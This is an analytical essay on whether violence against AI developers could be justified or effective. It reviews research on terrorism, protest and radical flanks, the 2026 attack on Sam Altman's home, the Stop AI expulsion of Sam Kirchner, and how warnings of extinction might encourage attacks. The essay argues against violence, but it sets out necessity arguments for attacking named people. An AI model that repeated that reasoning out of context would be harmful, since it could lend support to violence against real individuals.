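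Opportunities for lawful action have grown since then. In November 2026 Democrats won both houses of the US Congress, and they take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), campaign groups favouring AI safety did well and strong legislation became much more likely, although it would still need President Trump's signature. Until the new members have taken their seats, nobody can reasonably say that Congress has refused to act.

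The labs have also begun to discuss limits. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but warned in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that OpenAI's suggested measure would be easy to game.

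Violence can be a last resort only if lawful methods no longer have a reasonable chance of success. In December 2026 they still have one, even though the president may veto a bill and companies can abandon a voluntary limit when a rival pulls ahead. If every lawful method failed, the case for necessity would be stronger. But an attacker would still have to show that killing or injuring someone would make extinction less likely, and the failure of a bill in Congress would not be evidence of that.

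## Whether violence helps or harms a cause

The argument for attacking AI developers depends on violence making extinction less likely. Nobody has tested that directly, but political scientists and psychologists have studied what violence did for other causes. Their answers depend on which of four outcomes they measured:

- **Policy change:** whether governments do what the attackers want.
- **Public support:** whether bystanders become more sympathetic to the cause.
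- **The movement's strength:** whether it gains or loses members, money and allies.
- **The target's behaviour:** whether the people under attack change what they do.

Violence can achieve one aim and fail at another. The campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences frightened off many of the company's business partners, but Parliament responded with a law against the campaign's methods.

### How often violent groups get the policies they want

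*Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (Abrahms 2006) examined all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001. The groups had achieved three of their 42 stated policy aims, or 7%. Counting more limited progress as success raises the figure to 17%. By comparison, the leading study of economic sanctions, which have a poor reputation, found that they worked 34% of the time.

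Abrahms's method favored the groups, because he credited every success to violence, even where a peace process may have contributed, and ignored any backlash. Hezbollah achieved two of the three successes by forcing first foreign peacekeepers and then Israeli troops out of southern Lebanon. The third was the Tamil Tigers' control of part of Sri Lanka, which the army took back in 2009.

Both of those groups mainly attacked military targets. Groups that mainly attacked civilians had 28 of the 42 aims and achieved none of them. Abrahms explains this by arguing that people infer what attackers want from the harm they do. When attackers kill civilians, people in the target country conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, whatever they demand, and see no point in making concessions. If he is right, someone who attacked a researcher to win a treaty on superintelligence would mostly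 persuade officials that the attacker wanted to destroy the AI industry.

The contrast between military and civilian targets is weaker than it looks, because only two groups succeeded. The sample is also biased because it includes only groups that were still active in 2001, which leaves out any that had won and disbanded. Armed groups fought British rule in Cyprus and French rule in Algeria, for example, and both countries became independent. But those were fights over territory, where Abrahms's groups also did best, with three successes in eight attempts. Groups that wanted to transform a country's political system or destroy the country for its values failed all 22 times. A ban on superintelligence is unlike any of these aims, and it would need many governments to agree.

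Abrahms did not count publicity as a success, though he accepts that terrorism often brings it. In 1972 Palestinian attackers killed 11 members of Israel's Olympic team in Munich, and 18 months later the United Nations invited Yasser Arafat to speak. But publicity is a poor reason for violence over AI, because people can also get it peacefully. Jacob Coxon brought the fear of extinction to a huge audience by resigning from Anthropic.

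In a 2008 study, Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 large violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argue that this is mainly because far more people will join a march or a strike than a guerrilla army, and because a large and varied movement is more likely to win over soldiers and officials.

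But people often take up arms after a government has crushed peaceful protest, so violent campaigns may fail partly because they face harsher opponents. The data also leave out peaceful movements that never grew large, and some campaigns counted as nonviolent included rioting. The figures therefore don't show that renouncing violence would double a movement's chances.

Research on mass uprisings and guerrilla wars tells us little about a handful of attacks on executives in a democracy, which resemble neither. But if Chenoweth and Stephan are right that peaceful campaigns win because they attract more participants, an attack by one person is unlikely to help, since it adds nobody to the movement and may put people off joining.

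### How voters reacted to protests in the 1960s

Omar Wasow, another political scientist, studied how black-led protests affected American presidential elections between 1964 and 1972. He looked mainly at counties that were at least 90% white and within 100 miles of a protest. Nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the vote there by about 1.6 percentage points, and protests in which protesters used violence lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

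Those violent protests might have broken out in places where white voters were already leaving the Democrats, so Wasow used rainfall to isolate the protests' effect. After Martin Luther King was assassinated on 4 April 1968, there were 137 violent protests. Rain keeps people indoors, and rain in one week of April has no other obvious way to affect a vote in November. By comparing wetter counties with drier ones, Wasow estimated that violent protests lowered the Democratic vote by between 5.6 and 7.9 points. Rain earlier in April, or later in the month when there were few protests, did not predict the vote.

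Wasow also simulated the election 10,000 times without the violence, using a more cautious estimate of its effect, about two points. The Democrat, Hubert Humphrey, beat Richard Nixon in about 75% of the simulations. That figure is less certain than the others, because if nobody had killed King, the country would have differed in other ways too.

*Do protests work*, a review of such studies by a donor to PauseAI US, rates Wasow's evidence on violent protests as medium quality. It rates the evidence on nonviolent protests as low quality because that evidence doesn't use the weather method. The method can also give misleading results. In a similar study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, rain a month before the protests seemed to affect the vote almost as much as rain during them, so rain may have been correlated with something else that affected the vote.

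The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics have changed since the 1960s and that the riots of that decade were far more destructive than recent unrest. He and two colleagues also found the opposite effect in Los Angeles, where violent protest mobilised some voters and increased support for certain liberal measures on education. Other researchers found that, under some conditions, welfare spending rose after the 1960s riots. Rioting can therefore win concessions. It probably does so because it involves thousands of people with a shared grievance and threatens more disorder if nothing changes, whereas a firebombing by one person doesn't put that pressure on a government.

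Wasow's findings about the press are easier to apply to AI. Front-page headlines about civil rights became more common during waves of nonviolent protest, while headlines about riots followed violent protests. An attack on an AI executive similarly gives reporters a crime to write about, and voters may come to see AI safety as a question of public order.

### Experiments on public support

Researchers can measure public reactions more directly by randomly assigning people to read about peaceful or violent protesters and asking how much they support the cause. *Social movement strategy (nonviolent vs. violent) and the garnering of third-party support* (Orazani, Tabri and colleagues, 2021) combined 16 studies with a total of 4,598 participants.

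| Comparison | Average effect on support (d) |
|---|---|
| Nonviolent compared with violent tactics | 0.25 |
| Nonviolent tactics compared with a control group | 0.17, not quite statistically significant |
| Violent tactics compared with a control group | −0.03, no detectable effect |

The number d is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by how much individuals vary. When d is 0.25, a randomly chosen person who read about nonviolent protesters would be more supportive than a randomly chosen person who read about violent ones about 57% of the time. The 0.25 is the advantage of nonviolence over violence, though people sometimes quote it as the benefit of nonviolence by itself. These studies are good evidence that peaceful tactics attract more support than violent ones, but not that violence makes a cause less popular than it would have been with no protest at all.

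Other experiments did find that extreme protest harms a cause. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Robb Willer and two co-authors ran six experiments on movements including animal rights and opposition to abortion, and found that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. Their definition of "extreme" includes highly disruptive protests as well as harmful ones, so it covers more than violence.

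Critics suspect publication bias, since few researchers would want to write, and few reviewers to approve, a paper concluding that violence works. Orazani and colleagues did find larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones, so the true advantage of nonviolence is probably smaller than 0.25. But the advantage also appears in research less open to this bias. Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports a preregistered experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. Nonviolent tactics strongly increased support compared with violent ones, mainly because participants thought nonviolence was morally better, and less because they expected it to work. An attacker who hopes to win people over by getting results will therefore probably fail.

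None of these experiments reproduces the effect of a real attack on a named person. Participants usually read a short account of an organised protest and answer questions straight away. Reactions to an attempted murder could be much stronger, or people could treat the attacker as a disturbed individual and not blame the movement.

### Whether a violent fringe helps moderates

A movement's radical flank is the part that uses more extreme tactics than the rest. Chenoweth and Schock (2015) set out the case that a violent flank can help. It may make moderates seem less threatening, or create a crisis that politicians resolve by giving the moderates what they want.

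The best experimental evidence that radical tactics can help a movement comes from two online experiments that Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg published in 2022. The experiments had 2,772 participants in total, and covered animal rights and the climate. When part of a movement used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants supported its moderate faction more, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

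*The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports mixed results from two experiments with fake newspaper articles. A radical flank increased support for the moderates in a British campaign about university catering (485 participants). In an American campaign against fracking (455 participants), it reduced support for the radicals instead. People who already sympathised with the cause reacted more strongly.

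A moderate group might therefore gain some support after someone else's violence, but only if the public can tell the two apart. Experimenters can label the factions clearly, but real groups are easier to confuse. After the attack on Sam Altman's home, reporters turned to two groups with similar names, PauseAI and Stop AI, and Goldman reported that both had to explain that the suspect had never been a member. Moderates can also benefit from the contrast with a nonviolent radical group. Surveys before and after Just Stop Oil's nonviolent blockade of London's M25 motorway in November 2022 linked greater awareness of the group to more support for Friends of the Earth.

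More support in a questionnaire doesn't necessarily make a movement stronger. Chenoweth and Schock examined 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns and found that armed groups fighting at the same time did not improve the campaigns' chances of success. Fewer people took part in campaigns that had armed groups alongside them, and campaigns with fewer participants were more likely to fail. These campaigns mostly faced authoritarian governments, the armed groups were much larger than a lone attacker, and a correlation can't establish that the violence kept people away. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the extra sympathy in the experiments would bring in more activists.

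### Intimidation

Opinion research mostly ignores the people whom violence is meant to frighten. Critics add that an organisation that is feared enough can stop people from calling it violent, or make them direct their anger at its opponents. Anonymous surveys reduce that problem but don't remove it, and they still don't measure the effect on the targets. For example, a poll of the public would not have detected that Dario Ringach gave up his research on monkeys because he feared for his family.

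Violence can change a target's behaviour. But the companies that abandoned Huntingdon each gave up only one business partner, whereas an AI lab that stopped building AI would give up its main work. A few attacks would be more likely to drive away individual researchers than to stop a lab, and there is no reason to expect those who leave to be the most reckless.

In the Wall Street Journal article *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) reported that executives at AI companies were reconsidering their personal security and how they talked about their products. Neither change would make AI development slower or safer.

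### The effects of the April 2026 attack

Nobody appears to have published data on how the attack on Altman's home affected opinion, funding or policy on AI safety. Roytburg (2026), in *Online response to the attack on Sam Altman's house*, described a generational divide, but people who comment online are not a representative sample. YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech* (2026) polled Americans less than three weeks after the attack, and 84% said politicians are never justified in calling for violence against their enemies. The question was about politicians, so the result doesn't show whether anyone had changed their mind about AI.

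Later polls suggest that the attack did not destroy public support for caution about AI. In September, 86% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll supported independent safety standards for AI companies. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (2026) reported the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). But support might have been higher without the attack, and Coxon's resignation may have raised it since. The polls also measured opinions about AI, not about the groups that campaign against it. An attack could damage those groups' reputations without making anyone less worried about AI.

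The funding figures have the same weakness. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that political action committees favouring AI safety had become a major source of election funding. Leading the Future, a committee that had started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Donors could have had many reasons for both changes, and nothing connects either change to the attack.

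OpenAI's November proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human ability is weak evidence that the firebombing helped the cause. The proposal came more than seven months later, after Coxon's warning and an election in which candidates campaigned on AI. Altman was also already willing to acknowledge the danger. Hours after the attack, he wrote that fear of AI "is justified" and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics" (Fortune, 2026).

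The best-documented consequence for the AI safety community is that groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI had to spend time responding. Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was time to think about how to prevent extremism inspired by debates about AI safety. Nobody has shown whether the groups also lost members, donors or access to politicians.

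It is too late to survey people just before the attack, but researchers could still learn something about its effect on public opinion by showing a report of it to some participants, chosen at random, and then asking all participants what they think of AI regulation and of the groups that campaign for it. They would need to ask about the two separately, because the attack may have changed opinions of one and not the other.

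## Whether warnings of extinction encourage violence

After the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, some commentators blamed the people who had spent years saying that AI could kill everyone. That accusation can refer to several kinds of speech, and speakers ask different things of their listeners in each.

| Kind of speech | Invented example | Usual position in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | "Superintelligent AI could kill everyone." | Protected |
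| Moral condemnation of named people | "This executive is gambling with our lives and should be ashamed." | Protected, unless it includes a false and damaging claim of fact |
| Approval of violence | "Whoever attacked him did the right thing." | Usually protected |
| Incitement | Urging an angry crowd outside an office to storm it now | Not protected |

### The legal test for incitement

The American test comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, over a filmed rally at which he talked of taking revenge on the government. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if three things are true:

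1. The speaker aims to produce lawless action.
2. That action is imminent.
3. The speech is likely to produce it.

The second condition is strict. In 1973 the Court protected a protester who had told a crowd that they would take the street later, because "later" was too indefinite.

A public warning about extinction meets none of the three conditions, and a forum post praising a firebombing usually doesn't meet the second. Separate laws cover threats and asking a particular person to commit a crime. British law restricts more speech. The Terrorism Act 2006 covers statements that glorify terrorism if the audience could reasonably infer that they should imitate it, so the post could be a crime in London even if it is lawful in California.

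These tests determine when a government may punish a speaker. Speech that no government may punish can still make an attack more likely.

### Stochastic terrorism

Some writers call this lawful but dangerous speech "stochastic terrorism" ("stochastic" means random). They argue that when someone with a large audience keeps demonising a target, an attack becomes statistically predictable, although nobody can say who will carry it out or when.

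Suppose, using invented numbers, that a message reaches 100 million people and raises each person's chance of committing an attack by one in 100 million. On average, it would cause one additional attack. The idea that warnings encourage violence is therefore plausible, but no experiment could detect an effect that small, and it would be nearly impossible to prove that the message caused any particular attack.

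Critics also object that the term treats speakers as terrorists whatever they intended. On probability alone, a climate scientist's report could qualify if one reader in many millions burned down a ski resort. The term fits best when a speaker keeps verbally attacking a named person after seeing followers threaten that person. It fits general warnings poorly because they need not target a person.

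### The case that warnings contributed

The case that warnings of extinction encourage violence rests mainly on two men. Daniel Moreno-Gama, who is accused of the April attack, said videos by AI safety advocates led him to fear extinction. *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, a RealClearMarkets opinion piece, says his writings borrow phrases from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

The other man is Sam Kirchner, who co-founded Stop AI and disappeared in November 2025. Callers then warned San Francisco police that he had threatened to kill OpenAI employees, and the company locked down its offices there. Kirchner and two co-defendants, who were facing trial for blocking OpenAI's doors, had been due to hold a press conference on the morning he disappeared. Techdirt found the press release, which quoted Kirchner as saying that they were acting on a "legal and moral obligation".

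Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher quoted by RealClearMarkets, thinks the warning signs were there all along and asks how long "the people fueling AI panic" can avoid responsibility. A hostile commentary in Dossier argues that many AI safety advocates are utilitarians, so the greater the harm they foresee, the more extreme the response they can justify, especially once they decide that institutions have failed. But an attack won't necessarily prevent a harm just because the harm is great.

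If the allegations against Moreno-Gama are true, warnings of extinction very probably contributed to the attack by giving him a reason to choose Altman. It is much less clear that they persuaded him violence was justified. The advocates he named campaign for laws and treaties. When he talked about people excusing a killing, he meant the public reaction to Luigi Mangione, which had nothing to do with AI. Kirchner's talk of obligation is better evidence for the critics, since there is no obvious limit to what a duty to save everyone could justify. However, the press release cited that obligation to defend blocking a door.

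Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* instead suggests that the attack may have been foreseeable because the AI safety community raised the alarm before it had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action. It also observes that safety insiders condemned the attack while some ordinary opponents of AI celebrated it. On this view, the remedy is to involve more of the public and give frightened people something to do.

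Some people in the community would rather not involve the public. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) says they treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god one could awaken", but she thinks involving the public is not very dangerous. One or two cases can't settle who is right, but the argument for secrecy is weak now that most Americans have already heard the warnings.

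### Why people keep giving the warning

The main reply to the critics is Yudkowsky's point that misuse of a claim doesn't make it false. If AI does threaten everyone, voters and governments need to know, and they can't regulate a danger that nobody will describe. If the warning is wrong, the right response is to show why. This reply covers only honest speakers, so it doesn't excuse someone who exaggerates a probability to get attention or adds a needless insult.

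The warnings would continue even if campaigners stopped making them, because AI companies issue them too. According to Platformer, Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Platformer therefore found his appeal after the attack to "de-escalate the rhetoric" hollow. Elon Musk said in 2014 that AI developers were "summoning the demon".

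Warnings from inside the AI industry intensified in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In September, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman and Musk both backed it, according to Yildirim (2026) in *Politicians to Humanity*. A Google DeepMind researcher also left that month, fearing that humanity "might be running out of time", according to International Business Times' *AI Researcher Says He Left Google DeepMind Over Concern* (2026).

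Anyone who holds campaigners responsible for frightening Moreno-Gama must therefore hold Amodei partly responsible too. RealClearMarkets notes the overlap in language but says Amodei bears no responsibility for the violence. That is reasonable, and the same standard should apply to a campaigner who words the same warning equally carefully.

### Talk of inevitability

Some people in the AI safety community worry less about warnings of extinction than about the claim, often made alongside them, that nobody can stop the AI race. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, published after the attack on Altman, says that many people in the industry feel trapped in this race. It also says that some frightened people feel "deeply disempowered" and have lost faith in democracy, which at worst can lead to violence.

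There is some indirect evidence that hopelessness encourages violence. In a University of California, Davis, survey, people who had given up on politics were more likely than others to have increased their support for political violence. But hopelessness can also make people passive. A more dangerous message than hopelessness is that lawful methods have failed, time has almost run out, and one brave person could still make a difference.

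Journalists can spread the first part of that message without meaning to. Yildirim's article appeared on Gizmodo less than two months before the midterm elections, under a headline in which politicians told humanity to "drop dead". The article described real reluctance in Washington, but the headline made it sound final.

### Experiments on violent and moral language

The best-known work on violent metaphors is *Fueling the Fire* (2014), by the American political scientist Nathan Kalmoe. He randomly assigned people to read political advertisements that used either mildly violent words, such as "fight", or neutral ones, then asked whether they supported violence against political leaders and the government. The violent wording increased support among people with aggressive personalities, especially young adults, but not among people with calmer temperaments. An average for a whole audience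 could therefore hide the effect on the few people who matter most for preventing violence. The experiment measured only questionnaire answers given soon after reading, so it doesn't show that metaphors cause attacks.

*Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence* (Rai, Valdesolo and Graham, 2017) reports five experiments on dehumanising language. Participants became more willing to harm strangers for money when the strangers were described in dehumanising terms, but not more willing to harm them as punishment for immoral behaviour. People who want to punish someone need to see that person as a human being who could have chosen differently.

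An attack on an AI executive would usually be violence of this second, moral kind. Avoiding words like "monster" or "vermin" therefore does not remove the danger, because calling an executive a "murderer" treats him as fully human and still gives listeners a reason to punish him. However, the experiments used imagined harm to strangers, and real attackers may have mixed motives.

Research on moral outrage mostly concerns how it spreads. In 2017, William Brady and colleagues reported that in more than 500,000 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, each additional word expressing moral emotion was associated with about 20% more retweets. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) did not find this pattern consistently in other sets of tweets, and neither study measured violence.

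*Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests* (Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues, 2018) found nearly twice as many tweets with moral language on days when the 2015 protests in Baltimore turned violent. More arrests also tended to follow hours with more of these tweets. People may have been reacting to a situation that was already getting worse. But in the paper's experiments, people accepted violent protest more readily if they saw the issue as a moral one and believed that others shared their view.

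None of these studies tested warnings about AI, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Their results apply more directly to condemning people than to describing a danger, because a statement about the probability of extinction usually doesn't use violent metaphors or portray anyone as a villain.

### Why PauseAI disowned the leaders of PauseAI US

A dispute in 2026 was about this difference between describing a danger and condemning people. PauseAI told its supporters that it "officially disendorses" the current leadership of PauseAI US, the separate American organisation that Holly Elmore runs.

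PauseAI said it endorsed pointing out harmful actions but condemned attacks on people's character, because such attacks were inconsistent with its commitment to non-violence and because the movement would not win "by vilifying the people we're trying to bring to the table". The rule was fairly new. An earlier version of PauseAI's values asked members to be friendly and reasonable and not to sugarcoat their message, but had no rule about attacking character. The group's statement after the attack on Altman had already rejected personal attacks as unethical, whether or not they would help the cause.

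Elmore defends "callouts", her term for public criticism of individuals who work for AI companies or side with them. She introduced one post in June 2026 by saying that hesitating would "sell out the entire world for their comfort". She introduced another by saying that everyone she had called out had made "a conscious deal with the devil". In late 2025 she called a prominent researcher a "sellout" for joining Anthropic, according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, she told effective altruists that she now saw their movement as a facet of "the enemy".

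Many of Elmore's targets don't build AI. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, according to the podcast host Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. The dispute was therefore about how to talk about individuals, whether or not they develop AI, and not about whether to warn of extinction or use violence. Elmore herself had expelled Stop AI's founders over their plans to break the law, and no evidence links her language to any attack. It may also have mattered that some newcomers assumed she spoke for all of PauseAI, and that commenters suggested her reputation was costing it donations.

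Critics of the new rule said that condemning someone's character isn't violence, and they were right. People have to judge whether the head of a powerful company is honest before they decide how far to trust him. The rule works better as a policy for an organisation than as a definition of non-violence. An organisation can check what a company did more easily than what the company's employees are like, and the organisation's members tend to repeat whatever it says.

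Elmore has also called for Nuremberg-style trials of AI developers. Some critics took this as a threat to execute opponents under laws written after the fact. Defenders replied that societies offer courts as an alternative to private revenge. Asking the state to prosecute someone does not mean approving of private violence. But comparing researchers with Nazi leaders also accuses them of monstrous guilt, and a speaker could demand a criminal investigation without making that accusation.

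### How to warn without encouraging violence

Speakers can reduce the risk without hiding what they believe. Nobody has tested the following advice on warnings about AI, so it is based on the research above and on what is known about the recent cases.

The easiest first step is for speakers to be honest about uncertainty by giving a probability, saying whose it is and mentioning that other experts disagree. PauseAI's statement usefully includes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within three decades, but in the heading above it PauseAI claims that its views "echo scientific consensus". Researchers widely agree that the risk deserves attention, but not on its size or on whether to pause. Someone who sincerely puts the risk at 90% should still say so, because the aim is accuracy and frightened people will stop trusting a speaker they catch understating the danger.

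Warnings should also give listeners something lawful to do and a believable account of how it could work. In his essay, Amodei asked AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them and to cooperate with the government on safety standards. McKay (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*, doubted that any of these steps alone would slow development much, but readers could at least ask their representatives to demand them. A member of the European Parliament told PauseAI in February that she agreed with the group but needed more public support before she could act, which gives a constituent a good reason to write to her.

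Campaign messages can be too hopeful. PauseAI calls a pause "entirely achievable", and a supporter who takes that literally may decide after one defeat that democracy has failed. It is safer to explain that campaigns often lose several votes before they win one.

Criticism should concentrate on conduct. "OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety standards, and the governor vetoed it" is a serious charge that anyone can check, and it helps readers decide what to do about the next bill. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people* urges readers to vilify AI leaders, developers, investors and apologists, including people who do safety work inside the companies. Vilifying them gives readers people to hate and could discourage employees from speaking out or resigning. Stigma might deter some people from joining a lab, as its defenders hope, but campaigners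 can argue that the work is wrong without calling everyone who does it an enemy.

Finally, a speaker who names individuals or says that time is running out should reject violence in the same message, because people who see a shared clip or screenshot may never see the policy on a group's website. The rejection should be moral as well as strategic, as PauseAI's was when it wrote that the attacks on Altman went against its objectives but, "more to the point, they are morally wrong". Kalmoe and another political scientist, Lilliana Mason, have found that messages from Joe Biden or Donald Trump denouncing violence can reduce public approval of it. AI campaigners have far less authority over their audiences than a president, so they should expect a smaller effect. A technical paper that estimates the risk doesn't need a disclaimer, which would wrongly imply that its readers are dangerous.

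## What AI safety groups can do

Members of a group know one another, so they can do more than reject violence in public, where they mostly reach strangers. They can argue with a colleague who is losing faith in peaceful methods, refuse him money or call the police. These are examples of internal brakes, the norms, arguments and practices that members of a movement use to restrain its violence. Stop AI needed them in November 2025, when its members feared that one of its founders might attack AI developers.

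### Five kinds of brake

Busher and colleagues studied why most violent groups do less harm than they could. They looked at jihadists, the British far right of the 1990s and British animal liberation activists, and searched for occasions when members had argued against more violence, tried to prevent it or punished someone for it. They found five kinds of brake on violence.

| Kind of brake | Question behind it | Example |
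|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Will violence work? | Activists in the far-right British National Party (BNP) argued that violence was costing them public support |
| Moral | Is it right? | In 2013 al-Qaeda's leader listed groups of people whom followers should not normally attack |
| Self-image | Is this the sort of thing we do? | After an arson attack on a pub, an Animal Liberation Front (ALF) support group withheld the money it usually gave activists facing trial |
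| View of opponents | Are they all the same? | Some far-right activists felt a moral crisis after attacking people who only sold left-wing newspapers |
| Organisational | How does the group run itself? | Militants founded *Arkangel*, an animal rights magazine, to unite the movement, and moderates used it to criticise violence |

As the al-Qaeda example shows, a brake can limit a group's violence without making the group peaceful. A brake is also internal only if the person it is meant to restrain sees the people applying it as part of the same movement. An appeal from PauseAI may have no effect on someone who thinks PauseAI has sold out.

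### How brakes fail

Moral rules usually have exceptions, and people can persuade themselves that an exception applies. *How the "Internal Brakes" on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2021) gives the example of Al-Muhajiroun, a British Islamist group whose members had avoided breaking the law because doing so would make preaching and recruiting harder. When Islamic State declared a caliphate, they decided that supporting the caliphate mattered more. An AI safety group that forbids violence "while there is still time" would have a similar weakness, since a frightened member could decide that time had run out.

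Militants can also choose different heroes than moderates do. When moderate animal rights activists compared themselves to Gandhi, their militant colleagues pointed to the suffragettes, who used some violence. A single killing can also change a movement's self-image. Busher and colleagues cite the 1993 murder of David Gunn, an American abortion doctor, which broke with the anti-abortion movement's non-violent protests and opened the way to other attacks on doctors. AI safety groups therefore have good reason to condemn a first attack quickly and without excusing it.

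Harshly punishing open protest can also weaken the brakes on violence. In the early 1980s, many British animal rights activists switched from secret raids to mass daytime invasions of laboratories, which did much less damage. After mass arrests and heavy sentences, the movement moved back towards secrecy. Courts have so far been fairly lenient with Stop AI. Wynd Kaufmyn, a 69-year-old retired teacher, began a seven-day jail term on 14 August 2026 for helping to lock OpenAI's doors, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026). She had said she was willing to go to jail to "sound the alarm".

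Busher and colleagues described these brakes but did not measure how well they work. They also warn that frequent arguments against violence can be a sign that a group is close to splitting. In the groups they studied, many members already accepted some violence, whereas an AI safety group is trying to stop one member from committing a first violent act.

### Stop AI, 16–22 November 2025

Sam Kirchner moved from Seattle to the San Francisco Bay Area and co-founded Stop AI. He often declared his commitment to non-violence, and friends say they believed him. They also describe him as hot-headed and under great strain, and say he often talked about AI killing his sister. On 28 October, Stop AI elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, who wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did.

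Most of what follows comes from Hall, Kaufmyn and the group's own statement. Kirchner's side of the story is missing.

- **Sunday 16 November.** At a planning meeting, Kirchner argued with the others about the wording for a demonstration and walked out. That evening he allegedly demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused, and says Kirchner punched him several times in the head. Hall went to hospital, where staff examined him for concussion.
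- **Monday 17 November.** Hall says Kirchner apologised but complained that the movement was too slow and that he was finished with non-violence. Members called the San Francisco police, but say nothing came of it.
- **Tuesday to Thursday.** The group handled the matter privately. It was still in touch with Kirchner on Thursday evening.
- **Friday 21 November, just before 4 a.m.** Kirchner posted online that he was no longer part of Stop AI.
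- **Friday, 8 a.m.** The press conference he had planned with his co-defendants was due to start outside the court. He missed that day's hearing, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.
- **Friday morning.** Members found his home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. He had taken his bicycle and left his phone and laptop. They contacted the police again and warned the major AI companies.
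- **Friday, just before 11 a.m.** Police received an emergency call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. A recording of police radio mentions that he might have bought weapons.
- **Friday afternoon.** OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay indoors, and to take off their badges when they left. A senior member of its security team said there was no sign of an active threat.
- **Saturday 22 November.** Stop AI named Kirchner publicly, described the alleged assault and said it had expelled him.

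Stop AI has not said exactly when it expelled Kirchner. The accounts conflict on how specific the danger was. Callers told police that Kirchner had threatened to murder people at OpenAI, but Stop AI said on Saturday that it knew of no specific threat. City Journal reported that he had wanted the group's money to buy a weapon, while Stop AI said only that Hall feared Kirchner might get one.

Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* recounts that in early December the police were still looking for Kirchner and warned that he could be armed. He was still missing in mid-April 2026, according to Goldman, and nobody appears to have published news of him since. The reported charges against him concern the blockades, and the claims of assault and threats remain allegations.

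### What worked and what came late

Hall's refusal was probably the most useful single act, because it kept the group's money from Kirchner, whatever he wanted it for. Members also called the police about a friend while some of them were awaiting trial, and they warned companies they had spent a year protesting against. Nobody at a lab is reported to have been harmed, but the warnings may not be the reason, since Kirchner may never have intended an attack.

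Stop AI warned the labs too late. By Monday it knew that Kirchner had demanded money, renounced non-violence and allegedly assaulted someone, and it was worried enough to call the police, but it did not warn the companies until four days later. Stop AI explained that it had not thought Kirchner was an immediate threat or had a weapon. That was a reasonable guess, but the people making it were untrained volunteers judging a friend. They could have told a lab's security staff in confidence on Monday without raising a public alarm.

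If the police don't respond when members of an AI safety group first report someone who may become violent, the members should call again with a written account of what that person said and did.

It is much less clear that anyone should have acted before that week. An adviser to the group later wrote that he felt responsible for not realising how far Kirchner might go. In an October 2024 interview, Kirchner had said that criminal records don't matter if everyone will soon be dead, according to Techdirt. Kaufmyn made statements close to this one, which sounds ominous only now, and she stayed peaceful and served her time. She told reporters in November 2025 that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years and that she was not afraid of jail, KQED reported. Kirchner held nearly the same beliefs, but his conduct differed from hers from that Sunday onwards.

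### Whether expulsion made things worse

Stop AI could hardly keep a member who had allegedly beaten its leader and given up on non-violence, but the group was a large part of Kirchner's life. He had stayed in a homeless shelter for four months, according to Techdirt, and KQED describes Stop AI as mostly a small group of former housemates. Within a month, the group chose another leader and a different message, and then he lost his membership. If Arie Kruglanski is right that humiliation awakens a need to matter, this was a dangerous time to leave Kirchner alone.

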